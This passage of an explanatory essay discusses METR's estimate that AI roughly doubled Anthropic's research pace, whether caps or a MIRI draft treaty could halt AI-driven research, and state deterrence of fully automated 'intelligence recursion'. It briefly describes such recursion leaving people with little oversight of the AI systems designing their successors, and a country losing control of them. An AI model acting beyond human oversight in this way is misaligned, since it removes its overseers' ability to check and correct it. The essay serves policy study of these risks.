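Whether that is right depends on how strictly one reads the policy. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and now runs at 20. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 10 points, progress without AI would now be 12 points a year. On METR's central figures, AI has therefore multiplied progress by 20/12, or about 1.7. Anthropic's policy requires twice the pace it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, which would be 24 points a year. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet this condition. Cotra's summary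 of the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain the doubling, and METR's figures meet that version.

Anthropic also has to compare the present with its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's best stretch was a fifth faster than its average over that period, the required pace rises from 20 to 24 points here as well.

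However, the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. If the company forecasts that its next models will arrive even faster, it could meet the threshold before they arrive. METR saw such forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR's word "plausible" fits the public evidence better than a firm yes or no.

### What a doubling could lead to

Cotra worries more about what the doubling implies than about the threshold. In Cotra's model, a doubling at the start would have required a four- to ninefold gain in research labour. After a year of fast progress, Cotra guesses the gain is about tenfold, as if each researcher lived ten days for every calendar day.

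Anthropic staff reported a speedup of about 12 times in their polls, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her tenfold figure. The match is weak support, given METR's doubts about those polls. If the staff overestimated their speed as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the speedup would be about 8 times, which is below Cotra's figure but still within the range needed for a doubling at the start.

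Cotra writes that if faster research keeps producing models that speed up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes there are no obstacles, and Anthropic redacted the evidence about possible ones. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own ratings of its automation and got a slower result, in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

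The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

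The main evidence for the update in these forecasts is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm what METR found. If the speedup turned out to be 1.3 times rather than twofold, or to have some cause other than AI, much of the reason for the update would disappear.

### Other explanations of the same data

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the acceleration. Perhaps Anthropic was only later than OpenAI in training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace when it introduced such models in 2024, and coding agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's progress showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in pace in late 2025, which is visible even in the scores of its public models.

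Each company's pace seems to have doubled once. If AI had accelerated Anthropic's research on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect a second doubling, to four times the original pace. This argument is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, but not with its view of why the fast pace has lasted. METR's reasons for the latter view are redacted.

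Future data could help decide between these explanations. If a single improvement in training caused the speedup, Anthropic should stay at its new pace or slow down. If the cause was a strengthening feedback loop, it should speed up again. But a steady pace wouldn't rule out a large contribution from AI, because AI might be making up for ideas getting harder to find.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced the larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models alone, but not when the newer internal models are included. dprkay agrees that a jump alone can't explain everything, but finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but less than a doubling. The public chart has only a handful of recent points, so it is hard to tell a jump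 from a change in slope.

People also have reasons to distrust the company. On 12 September, its chief executive called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If METR is right, Anthropic was by then improving its own models about twice as fast as a year before. In November, the Future of Life Institute promoted an open letter that condemned the company for racing towards self-improvement. But the public version of the August report made the acceleration sound smaller than the private version did, which doesn't fit the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its progress to impress investors. The company may have wanted to avoid announcing that it had reached a threshold, or may just have been cautious about an estimate it thought was too high.

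### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about METR's report. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. The same month, the company announced two new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

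Anthropic does not seem to have halted or slowed its training in response. Even if it had crossed the threshold, its policy might not have required it to, because the duties to delay don't apply in a close race with a careless competitor.

Crossing the threshold would mainly have made outside review compulsory for any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. In August, review was still voluntary. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. METR read the private version anyway, because Anthropic had agreed to a broader assessment.

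Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If the company decides by then that it has met the threshold, a heavily redacted report will require an outside review.

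## Would halting frontier training stop AI-driven research?

If a government banned all large training runs because a company had crossed the threshold for automated research, the company would still have the models that had sped up its research and the chips to run them. Its AI agents could keep proposing ideas and testing them in small experiments. The ban would stop only the last step, the large run that turns the results into a new frontier model.

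Final training runs took up only an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If that estimate is right, a ban on final runs alone would not have affected the other nine-tenths. OpenAI could then have moved the freed computing to experiments, giving them 11% more than before. A cap on the size of every run would also block the largest experiments, but not the smaller ones.

### What would continue

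Some of this research could be useful during the ban. The company could use better methods in whatever runs the rules still allowed, and it could keep training the models it already had. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly post-training a single model to avoid the months a new training run takes. This approach would also get around a ban on new runs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives rough estimates that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute, although they cost more to run.

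Companies can also make existing models cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly because of cheaper hardware. If better software alone cut the computing a model needs by two-thirds each year, the same chips could run nine times as many automated researchers after two years, even if nobody trained a more capable model.

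Savings of this kind might run out during a long halt. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of them to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation mainly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, and a halt would prevent the training of better teachers. The existing teachers would still be very capable, since they would include the models that triggered the halt.

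### How a fixed cap loosens

If methods improve while the cap stays the same, a permitted run produces a more capable model each year. Its size in terms of today's methods is:

equivalent size = cap × (yearly efficiency gain)^years

If training efficiency triples each year, a permitted run two years from now will match a run nine times its size today. If automated research doubles the pace, the company makes two years of progress in one, so efficiency rises ninefold (3 × 3) each year. After two years, a permitted run will then match one 81 times its size today.

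The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Its first author, Anson Ho, now considers the figure too low. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he guesses that all software improvements together yield about a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent size after two years | The same, at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
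| 2 times | 4 times the cap | 16 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 6.25 million times |

The last row is hard to believe, but the guesses vary so widely that a government couldn't know how quickly its cap was loosening. Even a very low cap might not last long. If a government allowed only runs a hundredth the size of today's largest, a threefold yearly gain would bring permitted runs up to today's frontier in a little over four years, or just over two at double the pace.

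These figures are based on the assumption that a method found to save computing in the largest runs saves as much in smaller ones. There is now good reason to doubt this.

### Do better methods need bigger runs?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements had made language models so much more efficient. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same score. Most of the modern components each saved less than half of the computing. Together with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

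Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues to the scale of 2023 training runs, an early Transformer recipe has a 352-fold advantage at that scale. Better balancing model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and this also matters more in large runs. Everything else they counted adds a combined factor of only 2.6.

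The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of those doublings. In very small runs, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold.

If most progress in methods came from using a few discoveries in ever larger runs, a training cap that stopped runs from growing would also stop much of that progress. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in methods. New discoveries might also be harder to recognise under a cap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that saves memory. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

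The results also complicate any rule that lowers the cap as methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A government would have to choose which comparison to use before it could say how far to lower the cap.

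Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies an earlier version of these results to policy. In that version, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at a small fixed size. At the slower rate, a permitted run after two years would be equivalent to one 3.6 times larger, rather than nine times larger. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, the factor would be about 13 rather than 81. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the one-off switch to Transformers. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had thought, and that the case for also banning research is weaker.

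But the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs), and the conclusions concern runs more than 100,000 times larger. Ho calls a similar extrapolation in the earlier version heroic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had searched data on past models for improvements that grow with scale and found the effect negligible, though Ho now thinks such data are too poor to detect it reliably. LSTMs might also have done better at large scale if people had spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers.

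The experiments also left out better training data, which may have mattered more than better networks. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) describes a small experiment that compared network designs and datasets from 2019 with much more recent ones. The newer data accounted for most of the improvement. A company under a cap could keep working on its data, and some of that work might be worth more under a cap than without one. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor data helps small runs but stops helping when there is enough computing power.

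Some AI progress has not required larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Ho attributes this improvement mainly to better data.

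Researchers may be able to use small experiments to invent methods that help only at large scale. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* pointed out that the three largest advances Epoch AI had identified all began in tiny experiments. Automated researchers might also find methods for small runs that companies have had little reason to look for.

A cap would therefore probably slow progress more than the simple arithmetic suggests, but it is unlikely to stop it. It should do the most to slow work on new network designs and the least to slow improvements in data and post-training, which have become more important. The level of the cap matters too. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new improvements possible, which researchers then take time to explore. A halt at today's scale would leave many of these for AI to find, while a return to a much smaller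 scale, which researchers have had years to explore, would leave fewer.

### What else could a halt cover?

A broader halt could also limit the computing power companies use for experiments, the use of AI to do research, or research on more efficient methods.

| What the halt covers | What could continue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Small experiments, post-training below the limit, and AI research on existing chips | Better methods weaken the cap |
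| Experiment compute as well | Theory, very small experiments and the sale of existing models | Many kinds of work use the same chips |
| Use of AI as a researcher | Research by people | AI research looks much like ordinary programming |
| Research on more efficient methods, by people or AI | Use of existing models and work on specific applications | Scientific freedom, and ideas are easy to hide |

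In the threefold example, a ban on using AI systems as researchers would lower the factor after two years from 81 to 9, because human researchers would continue at their old pace. Only a ban on the research itself could bring it close to 1. The effect of limiting experiments depends on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, which is still in dispute. If they can't, limiting experiments might achieve most of what a research ban would, and nobody would have to judge which ideas are allowed.

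A ban on using AI agents for AI research would be hard to enforce, although it would remove the new source of speed and leave everything else alone. The same agent can speed up a hospital's database and a training program with very similar code, so an inspector would have to know what the code was for. If the ban had an exception for safety research, companies would have a reason to describe their other work as safety research.

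Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centres and AI companies on ways to pause particular kinds of automated research. This is less drastic than switching off the chips. They also warn that a government could abuse this power by slowing every company except the one it favours.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades.

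The treaty would limit both computing and research. It would measure computing in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list |
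| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

The hardware and training limits reinforce each other. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. The separate limit on further training exists because people have already downloaded many powerful models. Governments can't take those back, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

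The main limit on training is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows, and Forethought estimates that today's largest training runs use around 10^26 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one that large. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better training methods. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

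They also explain why computing limits would not be enough by themselves. If efficiency improves threefold a year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. The 16-chip limit would fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single H100 would exceed it. If automated research doubled the pace, the limit would fall to a fifth of a chip in two years. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

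Progress might also come in jumps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the Transformer alone produced a 7.2-fold gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. In an urgent case, a technical body under the treaty could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Even this emergency procedure might be too slow if a discovery spread within days.

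The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and ways of spreading training across many small sites to avoid inspection. The technical body would classify each restricted subject as either "controlled", which researchers could work on under supervision, or "prohibited", which would be illegal to research, fund, publish or teach. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

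The case for such a broad research ban depends heavily on the threefold figure. If Forethought is right that efficiency improves more slowly when runs stop growing, the 16-chip limit could last longer, and a narrower ban might be enough. But the treaty might have to last for decades, and even if efficiency doubled only every 13 months, it would grow about 600-fold in ten years.

### The case against waiting for a trigger

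Scher and colleagues oppose waiting for AI to reach a dangerous level before stopping. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so a halt planned for the last safe moment could easily come too late. In the meantime, companies would buy more chips, making them harder to track, and governments might start building secret data centres.

Their most important reason is that a halt would be much harder to verify once someone has trained a model that can do most AI research. Before then, a halt only has to prevent training. Afterwards, it also has to control what people do with the model, because the model could find methods that make up for the limits on computing. Checking this would take more invasive inspections. A halt triggered by the automation of research would, by design, start after such a model existed.

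This argument is stronger now than in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for their use to advance AI much. By October 2026, METR believed AI accounted for most of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If that is right, a treaty that limited only training would leave companies with models that can already speed up their research considerably. A treaty would also need rules on how people use those models.

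Yet hardly any government wants an immediate halt. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and they propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments might agree more easily to a trigger, because those that doubt AI will ever automate research could accept one without expecting to give anything up. To address the argument about control, though, the trigger would have to be set to take effect well before AI could do most of the research, and governments would need to have the inspections ready by then.

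### Scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also list other drawbacks of their plan: the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. An American law of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person does not work for the government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

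AI methods are harder to separate from ordinary science than bomb designs are. Suppose a team finds a way to train a model for reading medical scans with a tenth of the usual computing power. The treaty encourages medical AI, but if the method also works for language models, it is the kind of discovery the treaty is meant to prevent. The team might not know whether it does until the work is done. The treaty provides for secure reporting of accidental discoveries, but researchers might still avoid promising subjects if they could end up unable to publish.

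Tracking researchers and inspecting data centres could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a serious reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who thinks it is far off or impossible would see very little benefit in accepting new surveillance.

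### Could anyone enforce a research ban?

A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but an idea for a better training method can fit on a page, so the treaty relies partly on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview such staff and track where they work.

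This looks feasible while frontier research needs hundreds of experts, but automation could change that. If AI agents can do the work, a few people with enough chips could run a large research programme, and inspectors might have no reason to suspect them. Enforcing the ban would then depend mostly on monitoring the chips and what runs on them, which is also a problem in checking a halt more generally. Scher and colleagues already concede that a few researchers using ordinary computers might escape detection, especially if they were pursuing a completely different approach to AI.

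Partial enforcement could still slow research. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and a secret group could not easily recruit, publish or learn from others. But if the ban held back only honest researchers, the people still making progress would be those least willing to report what they found.

A research ban is particularly hard to sustain if training runs are allowed to keep growing. Forethought discusses *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project that would increase the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in methods. If the best methods benefit more from scale than others do, their advantage becomes easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

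### The jump when a halt ends

Progress delayed by a halt can arrive all at once when the halt ends. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year halt so that they could return to this trend as soon as the halt ended, their first unrestricted runs would use about 17 times as much compute as the last ones before it. If methods had also improved threefold a year, effective compute would be about 150 times as high.

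| What continues during a two-year halt | Growth in effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Neither chip purchases nor research on methods | None |
| Research by people only | 9 times |
| Chip purchases only | 17 times |
| Chip purchases and research by people | About 150 times |
| Chip purchases and automated research at double the pace | About 1,400 times |

Without a halt, companies would have reached the 150-fold level over the same two years, but they would have passed through several generations of models, and people could have studied each one before the next arrived. After a halt, companies might go from the old models to the new level in a single step. The two years would still have been useful if safety research, inspections and defences had improved during them.

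The evidence on scale makes the size of the jump harder to predict. Companies might find fewer improvements without large runs, so the table may overstate the gain from research. But Forethought points out that a method worth a threefold gain today might be worth 100-fold in much larger runs later. A company could spend the halt collecting methods that looked modest in small experiments, and would learn how well they work at scale only after the halt ended. The first large run might also fail, since companies would have had no chance to see what breaks at the new scale.

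The draft treaty would reduce the jump by restricting research. It would also let the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Companies could replace old chips and expand modestly, but not build up a stockpile. A country that left the treaty would still have its existing chips, though, and might be able to train a dangerous model quickly. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people could then no longer use AI systems that are already safe.

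## Could states deter each other from fully automated AI research?

A treaty like the one MIRI drafted would need the United States and China to agree first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, describes how each country could restrain the other without an agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could give its owner dominance, and they think such threats could keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their main example of a project worth sabotaging is fully automated AI research.

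### How the threat would work

The argument for deterrence is that governments would have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether or not they expected the project to succeed. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that China or Russia might do the same if the United States came close to superintelligence.

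The threats would escalate in steps. After a warning, a state might begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run so that it produces a worse model. If the project continued, the state could move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. After that, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step shows how far the attacker is willing to go and gives the rival a chance to back down.

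To make deterrence less dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other in advance which projects would provoke an attack. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and limiting the centres' defences, so that rivals don't suspect a bid for dominance.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

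minimum prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is an up-front cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, but 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Nuclear powers therefore protect their ability to retaliate. In the paper's model of an AI race, the country that comes second can't retaliate, because the winner dominates it completely.

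MAIM would therefore have to work by preemption. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could retaliate with.

### Why the line is at full automation

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. The paper suggests that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also written about completing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments can't base their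 security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

A recursion would also leave people with little oversight of the systems that design the next generation. Even a country's allies would have reason to object, because they would share the danger if that country lost control. Another, more practical reason for choosing this line is that rivals would have time to sabotage a recursion if, as Hendrycks expects, it takes months and is noticeable from outside.

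Drawing the line at full automation would let companies keep using AI in their research as long as people still took part. But by Amdahl's law, a laboratory where people still did a tenth of the work could move up to ten times as fast as before. A rival would have just as much reason to fear this laboratory as a fully automated one, but the laboratory could truthfully say that its research was only AI-assisted.

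### Could rivals see it happening?

Deterrence requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could know this. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but these are poor evidence of how advanced a project is. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. The United States could also miss a new method that needs far fewer chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

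False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a recursion, and that a spy agency detects 90% of the real ones but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100 projects, it would correctly flag 4.5 on average and wrongly flag 4.75, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

Full automation is particularly hard to detect from outside. A data centre running AI researchers uses about as much electricity whether or not people direct them. A spy would need to find out who sets the goals and whether anyone rejects the AI's proposals. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a rough estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up. It may be easier to establish how much work is left to people, but a foreign government would have to do so without the company's cooperation.

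Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. That margin would be smaller than it sounds, because if research ran ten times as fast, the rival would make as much progress during a two-month investigation as it used to make in 20 months.

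If both governments know they might fail to detect a rival's breakthrough, each has a reason to attack early. Arnold describes a spiral in which a country expects its rival to strike on suspicion and so decides to strike first. Spying could add to the tension, because secrets that show how close a rival is to a breakthrough could also help the spying country reach it sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. Governments would spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, they say, and MAIM would at least add warnings, talks and eventually inspections. This reasonably answers critics who blame their proposal for the fear itself. But it doesn't help governments know more about each other's laboratories, and a government that has promised to attack at a certain point needs to know more than one that has made no such promise.

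### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

The threat also depends on how much a country would lose by coming second. In an April 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. They also think nuclear powers could protect enough of their weapons to retaliate against a country with better AI. If so, the leader would not dominate anyone, and its rivals would have much less reason to risk a war.

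A defender of the strategy replied in the comments that a short delay can become a large gap in capability when progress speeds up. If two countries are six months apart and full automation makes research ten times as fast, the first country will make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before the second automates its own research. The same commenter counted stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

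This reply holds only if research stays that fast. Returns to research may diminish, or computing power may run short. Even a large lead in AI might not produce a decisive military advantage, because the leading country would have to protect itself against almost every weapon its rival could launch in return. If the rival had 600 nuclear warheads and a first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would be left.

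Governments may overestimate the danger, though, and they will act on what they believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely a preventive conflict is, and places those who proposed the strategy at the high extreme. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would have to be very confident of the danger before it attacked a nuclear power. But the threat of attack might deter a rival even at lower levels of confidence, since a cautious government could hold back if it saw even a modest chance of losing data centres worth billions of dollars.

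### Is the line precise enough?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. No one should be able to do what is forbidden without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and everyone must know where it is.

MIRI thinks the recursion line is about as late as a line could be. The same AI agents could write ordinary software one day and do autonomous AI research the next, so a rival would have little warning. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026. If that share rose by three percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in about two years, and no single month would look like the start of a recursion.

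Drawing the line earlier, at the development of models that could run a recursion, brings other problems. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it isn't trying to. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after the initial training. A foreign government would have even less information.

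Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". But if hackers shut down the American power grid, the outage would be obvious, and only the response would be in doubt. With AI research, governments might also disagree about whether anything had happened. The legal comparison is limited too, because a court can hear evidence before it decides how a vague law applies.

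The two do accept that a line can be too vague. They reject "AGI" as a threshold for sabotage because a rival would not know what to avoid. They argue that governments could use regular talks to clarify how they would respond to particular developments. Inspections could also support earlier lines if recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

MIRI objects that this is circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect one. It could threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, but MIRI doubts this would be wise. MIRI would rather draw the line at something easier to see, like the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, but this would also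 delay useful AI.

### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money they would rather spend on research.

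Damaging a project is easier than stopping it. If a saboteur spoils a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a company's chips and slowed its research in proportion, automated research running at ten times the normal pace would still run at about nine times.

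In two series of war games that MIRI describes, the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but didn't stop it. The players were guessing what sabotage could achieve, so the games are weak evidence, but they show how two countries could attack each other repeatedly and keep racing.

Physical attacks would do more damage. But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued in a 2025 commentary that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds that a country might reach superintelligence before it was attacked and then be able to prevent the attack.

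The RAND commentary also questions why a threatened country would stop. A country that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would in a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. This objection is strong against a threat that covers all advanced AI, but weaker against one that covers only full automation, because a country that complied could keep its data centres, its products and its AI-assisted research, all of which it might lose in an attack.

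Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose a less provocative way of developing AI. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These effects would slow a race to full automation, but not halt it.

### Would it escalate?

Sabotaging a rival's AI project could start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy to show that vague threats can deter. If they are right, that policy should also deter China from crippling an American AI project.

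Mild attacks might not remain an option either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles.

Covert attacks may also fail to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, which Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to do. They say sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out, but a developer may mistake a spoiled training run for a technical fault or blame the wrong country. To be sure the rival understands the warning, the attacker has to reveal what it did, which makes retaliation more likely.

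The RAND researchers feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja expect escalation anyway without cooperative measures. They think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer war to falling behind.

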